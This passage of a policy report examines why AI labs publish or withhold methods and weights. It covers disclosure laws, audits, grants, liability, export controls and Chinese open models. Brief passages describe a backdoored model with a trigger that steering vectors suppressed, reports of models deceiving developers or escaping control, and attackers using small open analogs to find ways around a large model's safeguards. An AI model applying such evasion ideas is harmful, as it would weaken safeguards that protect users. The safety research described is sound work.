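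The effect of a lab's country is hard to separate from other influences on its openness. Chinese labs face limits on buying advanced chips, have much less investment available and compete with one another for the same attention. Foreign customers may also be more willing to run a Chinese model on their own hardware than to send data to a Chinese company. Policy could strengthen these incentives to release models openly. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. But not all Chinese companies are open. ChinaTalk notes that Tencent and Baidu sell their flagship language models as closed services, and that ByteDance's leading video model is also closed.

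The sample is too small to show whether a lab's country affects its openness. All four Chinese labs in the table publish methods and release weights. If Ai2 and Mistral also count as open, six of the eight labs are open. If those six were chosen at random, they would still include all four Chinese labs 21% of the time. The Chinese labs also watch and copy each other, so they are closer to one case than to four. The choice of labs also makes openness look more common than it is, because a small lab that publishes nothing is unlikely to become known.

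### A small lab that publishes nothing

By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion without releasing a model or a research paper. It became known anyway because its co-founder was already famous. Strong researchers and limited compute are therefore not enough to make a lab publish.

The most useful comparison for Safe Superintelligence is DeepSeek before 2026. Both put research ahead of products, and neither depended on sales. DeepSeek used that freedom to publish while Safe Superintelligence stayed silent, so patient funding permits openness but doesn't cause it. The founders' views differ accordingly. Sutskever said in 2023 that sharing powerful AI was a mistake, and in a November 2025 interview he declined to discuss one technical question because labs no longer talk about all their ideas freely. But the two labs are also in different countries, and Safe Superintelligence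 gives safety a much larger place in its plans, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the founders' beliefs.

Safe Superintelligence also has less to gain from publishing than most small labs. Sutskever's reputation helps it attract researchers and investors, and it has no users who need documentation. Its value depends almost entirely on discovering something larger labs don't have. If it published its methods, those labs could use the discovery before Safe Superintelligence had a product to sell.

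The company may also be less short of research compute than its size suggests. Sutskever argued in the same interview that larger labs use much of their compute to serve users. OpenAI used about half of its compute this way in 2025. A lab with 5% of OpenAI's total compute that used all of it for research would therefore have about 10% of OpenAI's research compute, which is still a large gap.

Outsiders can't tell whether Safe Superintelligence is withholding valuable methods or has yet to find any. Its first product or next funding round would give better evidence. If it starts to publish then, while still short of compute, the need for customers or investors will explain this better than the shortage.

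## Laws that require AI companies to disclose information

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of large AI models to disclose information they would rather keep secret, but none of these laws requires a company to publish a method that a rival could reuse. The public gets safety policies, summaries of test results and, in Europe and California, a description of the training data. Regulators get more but must keep most of it confidential.

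### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. It lets the European Commission fine the developers of these models from August 2026. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

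| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summary of the training data | Safety framework, basic facts about each model, summaries of risk tests | Same as California |
| What only officials get | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents involving the most capable models | Incident reports, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use |
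| Trade secrets | Officials must protect them | Company may redact them but must explain why | Same as California |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU law comes closest to requiring companies to disclose methods. A developer must document the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques, main design choices, data and compute. OpenAI left most of this out of its GPT-4 report. But the developer has to show the documentation only to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and only if they ask. Companies that build the model into their own products get a shorter version, which includes the architecture and number of parameters, though the developer can protect its trade secrets.

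The public summary of training data follows a template from the Commission. Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of websites they scraped, by amount of content taken. They don't have to explain how they filtered the data for quality or mixed the sources. Rivals would probably want that information most, since Patel and Han found that better data improved training efficiency more than better recipes did.

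The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It includes a standard form for the technical documentation and only encourages companies to consider publishing the contents. Companies with the most capable models also send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The Act exempts many open models from the documentation requirements.

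California's law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release such a model, they must publish the release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their tests for catastrophic risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework describing how they decide that a model is dangerous, protect its weights and respond to incidents.

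None of these items explains how the company trained the model. The company can put them in a model card or system card, so the law would not have forced Meta to write the technical report it never published for Llama 4. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, Anthropic supported the bill, and several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes. Anthropic guards its training methods closely and would probably not have supported a law that exposed them.

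If a company redacts a trade secret from a document it publishes under the California law, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. METR had to negotiate a similar right to tell readers about the redactions in its assessment of Anthropic. The law also bars companies from using contracts to stop staff who manage catastrophic risks from reporting dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not protect staff who make the same information public.

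New York copied most of California's text, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while California requires only a description of its approach. The office that administers New York's law may also consider further "publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to make companies publish more, but it would have to justify a demand for training methods on those grounds.

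New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and that the amendment reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

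These sums are small for a frontier lab. A method that cuts Anthropic's compute spending by 1% saves it about $33 million a month, or more than $1 million a day. In both states, the penalties for failing to publish apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU can fine much more, up to $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

### Which levels of disclosure the laws reach

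The next table sorts the required disclosures by how much they would reveal to a rival. Safety frameworks and incident reports don't fit on this scale, because they describe how a company manages risk rather than how it built a model.

| Level | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a model | Public | Public | Public |
| Test results | Officials; sometimes a public summary under the Code | Public summary of risk tests | Public summary of risk tests |
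| Method | Officials, on request | Not required | Not required |
| Code | Officials, if they evaluate the model | Not required | Not required |
| Weights | No release; officials can demand access to the model | Not required | Not required |
| Training data | Public summary | Public documentation, under a separate law | Not required |

A separate California law covers far more developers than SB 53 does. It requires any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to post documentation about the system's training data on its website, according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The requirement took effect in January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022.

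Secret methods can help a company stay below the thresholds in the state laws. By Kaplan's account, most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ operations, even counting the later stages of training as both laws do, so neither law required a transparency report from Anthropic for them. As a company's training becomes more efficient, it can release more capable models without having to file such a report. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. The EU applies its stricter duties from 10²⁵ operations, so they probably cover many more models.

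The state laws require even less disclosure from labs with little compute. If DeepSeek earns what Liang suggested to investors, its revenue will be below the threshold at which a developer must publish a safety framework. A developer such as Safe Superintelligence doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases a model.

### Evidence on compliance

It's too early to tell whether these laws have made published documents more informative. California's first official summary of safety incidents is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, a few weeks before California's law took effect and four months after companies' duties under the EU law began. The average score was lower than in 2024. This drop is only weak evidence against the EU law, partly because the index could not include documents that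 companies showed only to officials.

California's legislators wrote in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. The law's first effects may therefore be to improve the weakest reports and to stop other companies from withdrawing what they already publish.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the US Senate in a September letter that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They added that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies kept their own safety commitments. The letter does not compare documents from before and after the laws, and companies could have behaved as it describes without breaking California's law. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical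 incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Even when a company must report an incident, the report is exempt from public-records requests.

Researchers could test the laws' effect by scoring each company's model cards from before and after January 2026 against the same checklist. If the California law increased disclosure, scores should have risen more for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations than for smaller models from the same companies.

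### Federal bills

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency reports and incident reports. The incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to Capitol Releases.

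An earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended use, restrictions, risk assessments and safety measures, with redactions for trade secrets, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. This list is close to California's and includes nothing about training. The draft allowed much larger penalties, of up to $1 million a day. A fine of that size is about equal to the value of a method that saves 1% of Anthropic's compute, so it could make secrecy unprofitable if the law covered methods. Trahan has since revised the bill, which remains the least prescriptive of the three.

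Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) said in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He said they could evaluate and report risks and "ensure transparency".

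The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The government could also require a company to state and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. Officials would learn a great deal about a lab's research plans, though most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

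According to Hashim and colleagues, the bills differ mainly in who examines a model and what the government can do with the findings. None would add a requirement to publish training methods. The two stricter bills would give outsiders much more information than any current American law does, but only to officials and approved evaluators.

### Why access can replace publication

Publishing a method lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it also lets rivals use the method. Lawmakers concerned about safety mainly want the claims checked. If an auditor can check them confidentially, lawmakers have less reason to require publication, and the company keeps its advantage.

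Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone would not be enough, because many details that matter for safety are confidential for good reasons and readers would need expertise to interpret them. They propose giving auditors access to a model's internal workings, the training process, company records and staff, and information about how the company divides its compute. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get the conclusions or a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would see the full report.

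Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out any deception serious enough to affect the result. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

An audit barely changes how much a secret is worth each month, but the company might not keep the secret as long if an auditor leaks the method or joins a rival. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting that risk with waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. A company would therefore usually lose much less from an audit than from publishing. One could expect labs to offer audits when legislators threaten something worse for them.

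When a company shows information only to an auditor, other researchers can't build on it, and readers have to trust the auditor's judgement, as they do with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

Officials can also share confidential information widely without making it public. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Congress has not yet voted on any of the bills, but Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors.

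### Securities law

Laws that protect investors can require companies to disclose information that AI laws don't cover. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a description of its business, finances and risks with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing becomes public before the sale. It can't leave out facts if doing so would mislead investors. There is no general exception for trade secrets, although companies can redact some details from the contracts they attach. Investors who lose money because of a misleading filing can sue.

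Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. That month, the news site Infobae reported that, according to the filing, Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. METR's redacted assessment covered the same subject, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

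Rivals learned from the filing roughly how far Anthropic had automated its programming. They can use the figures as a target, much as they use benchmark scores, but the figures don't show how Anthropic achieved them. Anthropic may have been happy to publish the figures anyway, because they make it look productive. The law did make them more credible, since a false figure could lead to lawsuits. Investors mainly want to know what the company can earn, so they would rarely need a description of a training method. Securities law is therefore likely to make companies disclose results, costs and risks more often than methods. A private company such as Safe Superintelligence does not have to make such a public filing.

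### A proposal to require small open models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that would go further than any of these by requiring every lab that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" of it. The analog would have a similar architecture, and the lab would train it on the same data and towards the same objectives, then distil the large model into it. Researchers could study the analog and apply what they learned to the large model.

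The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the original. An analog with 8 billion parameters could correspond to an original with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion, which would help the lab hide the original's size. The lab would have one to three months after launching the original to release the analog's weights under a permissive licence, with a model card and a general description of the data. Regulators could fine labs that didn't comply, or temporarily stop them from releasing new models.

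It is unclear how much of its method a lab would have to publish. Upadhyay and colleagues want it to release the training or distillation scripts, or equivalent documentation, so that others can reproduce the analog, but they would also let it keep its proprietary optimisers, training infrastructure and detailed training data secret. Nobody could fully reproduce the analog without knowing how the lab had optimised it and on what data. If regulators strictly enforced the reproducibility requirement, this would be the only law or proposal discussed here that made companies publish reusable methods. If they gave priority to the secrecy exemptions, a lab could comply by disclosing little more than the architecture, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

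Upadhyay and colleagues use Meta's Llama models as an example of what such releases could achieve. By their count, the first Llama paper had about 15,800 citations, and the most popular version had more than 7.7 million downloads. More than 60 peer-reviewed studies had used Llama models to develop safety tests, defences or ways of understanding models. They report that Meta saw no measurable loss of revenue from selling access to its models.

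Llama is good evidence that researchers use open weights when they can get them, but weak evidence about lost sales, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to models, and a cheap analog could replace some of their smaller products. Llama also doesn't test the central idea, because Meta was releasing its main models rather than small copies of a secret one.

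Cost is a weaker objection. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of initial training. This looks too low for a model that has to learn from the same data as the original. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses all 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3, needs about 7 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running at typical efficiency would complete about 8 × 10²¹ in 5,700 hours. The initial training would cost around $6 million, or about 90 times the $70,053 estimate. That is still less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

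Findings from an analog are much less certain to apply to the original. The best evidence comes from steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to misbehave whenever its input contained a trigger. They found a vector that suppressed this behaviour and adapted it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger models had responded to the trigger nearly every time, but with the adapted vector they did so less than 5% of the time. One of the researchers, Narmeen Oozeer, also co-wrote the proposal.

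A second team moved vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as a vector made for that model. The target model was at most eight times as large as the source in these two studies, but it would be 20 to 200 times as large under the proposed law. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that the research is at an early stage and that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models, in which case the analog would lack the most worrying abilities.

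If safety techniques transfer well, attacks may transfer too. Someone with the analog's weights could search unnoticed for ways around its safeguards and then try them on the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues propose security tests, a delay of up to three months and filters on the analog's output to address this. The tests and the delay would give the lab time to fix problems in the large model. The filters would do little against a determined attacker, who could run the downloaded model without them.

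## Policies that change the reward for publishing

Governments can also influence publication without requiring disclosure. A grant can raise what a company gains by publishing, the threat of a lawsuit can lower it, and a crackdown on copying can help a company keep a secret longer. Most policies of this kind affect the release of weights much more than the publication of methods.

### Europe's exemption for open models

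The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The developer still has to summarise the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

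Many well-known open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a developer loses it by charging for the model, banning commercial use or making the largest users negotiate a separate licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail this test. The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Luong (2026) puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵ in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China. Alibaba kept that model closed, but it would have been over the threshold even if it had been open.

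The exemption is also worth little to a company with a valuable secret. In the earlier example with a break-even point of 6 months, saving $1 million in paperwork costs by publishing would move that point later by about three days.

A company also doesn't have to publish its training methods to qualify for the exemption. If it released the weights and architecture, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it would no longer have to document its training techniques even for officials. The exemption therefore rewards companies for releasing weights, while regulators learn less about how the models were trained.

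### Public money with conditions

A funder can make publication a condition of a grant. In 2024 the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge gave four start-ups a total of €1 million and 8 million computing hours on public supercomputers. In return, they had to release their models for at least non-commercial use or publish their findings. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2, the non-profit that publishes nearly all its work, to build fully open models for science.

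These amounts are tiny for frontier labs. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have supplied 8 million hours of computing in less than five hours. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $152 million on compute and infrastructure about every day and a half.

A grant is more likely to persuade a lab to publish if the lab spends little on compute. Suppose a method saves 1% of a lab's compute spending, would stay secret for two years and would bring in $60 million if published. For a lab that spends as much as Anthropic, keeping the method secret is worth about $790 million, so a funder would have to add more than $730 million to make publishing worth more. For a lab that spends a tenth as much, secrecy is worth about $79 million, and a grant of about $19 million would be enough.

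The funder also risks paying for a lab's least useful results, because the lab can keep its best ones and the funder can't see what it has held back. The funder can reduce this risk by paying for specific experiments in advance and requiring the lab to publish whatever it finds. But labs would still tend to apply with projects whose results they didn't mind sharing.

Free or cheap compute without such a condition could even make a lab more secretive, because an efficient method is worth more to a lab with more compute. Luong notes that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposes national marketplaces for compute. These marketplaces would help university researchers, who usually publish anyway, but companies that used them might publish less.

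### Letting rivals share safety findings

Competition law may discourage labs from working together on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways they could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents to one another, sharing alignment methods and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. A regulator might treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, or object to competitors exchanging sensitive information.

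Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from cooperating, even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what cooperation the law permits. The same year, American regulators withdrew guidelines in which they had recognised that consumers may benefit when competitors collaborate. Felstead suggests new guidance, and legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing. One such law, from 1984, limits the damages that companies in a registered research venture can face.

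It's unclear how much cooperation the current uncertainty about competition law prevents. The large labs already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in summer 2025 and published the results. Legal protection would probably matter most for joint pauses, because they most resemble the agreements that competition law forbids.

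Such protection might not lead to more publication. A lab doesn't need an agreement with a rival to publish a paper, so publishing a safety method already carries little antitrust risk. Protecting private exchanges would make them more attractive but leave the reward for publishing unchanged. Labs would then learn more from each other, while outside researchers might learn less. Legislators could avoid this by protecting an exchange only if the labs also publish the findings, except for details that would help attackers.

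### Liability and approval before release

If a developer has to pay for harm that other people do with its model, releasing the weights becomes riskier. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state sue a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer's duties would have covered many versions of its model that other people had modified.

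Suppose a company expects to gain $60 million by releasing a model's weights but faces a 1% chance of paying $5 billion in damages. The expected damages are $50 million, which removes most of the gain. A start-up with only $200 million faces the same risk but can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million. Liability may therefore discourage rich companies more than poor ones from releasing weights, unless the law requires developers to carry insurance.

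A paper on a training method carries much less legal risk, because a victim would struggle to show that the method caused a particular harm. Papers on safety are an exception. If a company publishes evidence that its model is dangerous and someone later uses the model to do harm, the paper could help prove that the company knew. Liability could therefore discourage companies from publishing the findings the public most needs, although it would also encourage them to fix the problems.

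Approval before release would also affect open weights more than closed models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that access to the American market could depend on passing tests. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitor users. Those measures don't work on downloaded weights, and the developer can't recall the weights, so a test that treated both kinds of model alike would probably block more open releases. A company could still explain how it trained a model that it couldn't release.

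The review that the White House introduced in August 2026 puts little pressure on open or closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models to the government before release, and that the framework states it does not restrict open models after release.

### Controls on exports and copying

Governments can also restrict foreigners' access to a model on national security grounds. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

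The order limited the use of two closed models, but it may have raised the reward for open ones elsewhere. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, especially if users could download them (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). A foreign business can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer or a government later cuts off access.

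American export rules generally don't apply to technology that its owner has published. A company may need a licence to share a controlled method with a foreign employee, but not to discuss a public paper. This gives companies only a weak reason to publish, because none would give up a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid applying for a licence. A government that wanted to stop the spread of training methods would have to change this exemption, and researchers might then need permission to publish.

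Efforts to stop distillation favour secrecy in a different way. In April 2026 the White House promised to help American developers detect foreign companies training models on their outputs, and to promote information sharing between developers, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to extract a model's reasoning, banned tens of thousands of accounts and begun charging for some malicious requests. It said these measures had cut by 90–99% the amount of reasoning that others could extract.

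If defences against distillation work, a company's advantage lasts longer. Suppose a company loses the advantage from a secret method after 6 months on average, and distillation accounts for half of the monthly risk of losing it. Blocking 90% of distillation would extend the average to about 11 months. If the advantage is worth $10 million a month, the secret's value would rise from $60 million to $109 million, and a company that had been undecided about publishing would keep the secret.

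Copying can also make a company less open. Luong reports that Meta moved away from open weights partly because it feared that Chinese labs, particularly DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their own work. Meta might therefore have released more if it could have kept particular rivals from using the weights. Defences against distillation don't prevent such use, because they protect only models that the developer runs itself.

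### The American debate over Chinese open weights

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 restarted an argument in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had considered several restrictions in 2025, including adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials blocked the proposals because they worried about stifling innovation, but some of those opponents had since left.

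Making hosts liable would have badly hurt a lab like Moonshot, because it relied on other companies to run Kimi K3 for users it couldn't serve itself. If those companies had refused to run the model, releasing the weights would have brought Moonshot fewer users.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter on 24 July asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, prevent customers from becoming dependent on one supplier and let many researchers look for flaws. They accepted that nobody can control weights after release, but said defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted targeted legal remedies for its unlawful use. Microsoft says more than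 270 companies and organisations eventually signed. OpenAI signed later, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or the Chinese army from using them. He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory tests. He agreed that open weights help competition but doubted that they always help defenders more than attackers. With biological weapons, for example, an attacker might act quickly while a defence took years to develop.

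These positions suit the companies' businesses, as Artzi observed of the wider debate, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. The letter's signatories asked for more compute for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and tests, but they didn't ask companies to explain how they train their models.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models but defended open weights in general, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Congress has focused on government purchases. The table lists the main measures, using Zhou's account of the bills and McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) for the chip rule.

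| Measure | Whom it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List action over distillation | Chinese labs | None by mid-October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Still a proposal in mid-October 2026 |
| Rule on remote access to advanced chips | Chinese companies that rent computing abroad | Issued in November 2026 |

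In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models. The companies they had investigated included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their recommendations include building American alternatives, tracking where Chinese models are used and punishing illicit distillation. As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not broadly banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market.

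Purchasing bans reduce what a Chinese lab gains by releasing weights, but they don't apply to its papers. The Senate provision covers models that others derive from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A company that read a DeepSeek paper and trained its own model from scratch would not be using a derivative in that sense.

Restricting Chinese models could lead American labs to release more open models or fewer. Government customers who can't use Chinese models create demand for domestic open ones, such as Beam, which the start-up Reflection AI released in October. But Baidu and OpenAI both released weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, and closed labs would have less reason to do the same if Chinese models disappeared from the American market.

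### Whether chip controls made Chinese labs more open

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in order to slow Chinese AI. If a shortage of compute encourages openness, the controls may also have made Chinese labs more open.

Chinese labs have much less compute. By the estimates that Luong collects, xAI's Grok 4, the largest American training run of 2025, used about 33 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion that year, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, although another estimate puts Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. Chip controls can't explain the whole gap, because Chinese labs have also had less money.

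The controls have also had gaps. Until the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could legally use advanced American chips in other countries over the internet. A White House official said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the official was right, Moonshot was less short of compute than the rules imply, and its success is weaker evidence of what a shortage can lead to.

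Luong argues that limited compute pushed Chinese labs to experiment with alternatives to ever-larger training runs. Many of their published methods save memory or computation, which fits this argument. But she leaves open whether China's openness is a strategic choice or a response to necessity, and her evidence supports several other explanations.

Chinese government policy favors open-source AI. Its 2017 AI plan encouraged open-source platforms five years before the chip controls, and the State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 prioritized an open-source ecosystem. The House committees say China is deliberately using open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and state investors that help labs survive heavy losses.

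These documents show what the government wants, but they are weaker evidence of why companies release models. Much of the support Luong describes, such as cheap electricity for data centres and subsidies for people who use AI services, can help closed models as well as open ones. But she also reports that Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions specifically in open-source AI. ChinaTalk's claim that the government praised openness without funding it was therefore too strong, although millions are a small part of what a large lab spends.

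Weak demand for paid software may matter more. Luong writes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software than consumers elsewhere, so a lab that gives away a model loses fewer sales. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of the price of GPT-5.2, which scored the same on an index of model ability. The low price may reflect weak demand, but it could also come from an efficient model or fierce competition. And ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu still sell closed models in the same market.

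Chinese labs also want users abroad, and openness has helped them reach developers. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By the end of that year, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Openness has done less to win ordinary users. American models received 93% of worldwide visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025. The House committees add that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. We would expect this if labs had opened their models partly to find customers they could charge later.

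Luong also uses Epoch AI's data to compare the cumulative number of open models from each country. Between 2022 and 2025, the Chinese total grew from 32 to 337 and the American total from 213 to 622. China's total grew much faster in percentage terms, but American developers added more models, 409 compared with 305. The timing doesn't help to identify a cause either, because the chip controls began in October 2022 and ChatGPT came out a month later. The controls and the commercial boom could both have contributed to what followed.

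Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax kept their flagship models closed in 2024 but opened them in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. The chip controls, official support for open source and the weak software market were all in place in 2024, so none of these explains the change by itself. The controls probably had more influence on which methods Chinese labs developed than on whether they opened their models.

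The November 2026 rule allows a better test, because some Chinese labs relied more than others on chips in foreign data centres. If a shortage of compute makes labs more open, the labs that lost the most rented capacity should increase their publication of efficient methods and their release of weights in 2027 by more than Chinese labs that mainly used chips at home.

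## Earlier fields in which publication norms changed

AI companies have withheld many of their methods for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether the practice will last. In several older fields, publication norms changed long enough ago for historians and economists to study the consequences. Mining engineers, electronics firms, drug companies and geneticists became more open. Nuclear physicists became more secretive, and cryptographers resisted their government's attempts to make them do the same.

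### Cornish mines and Cleveland ironworks

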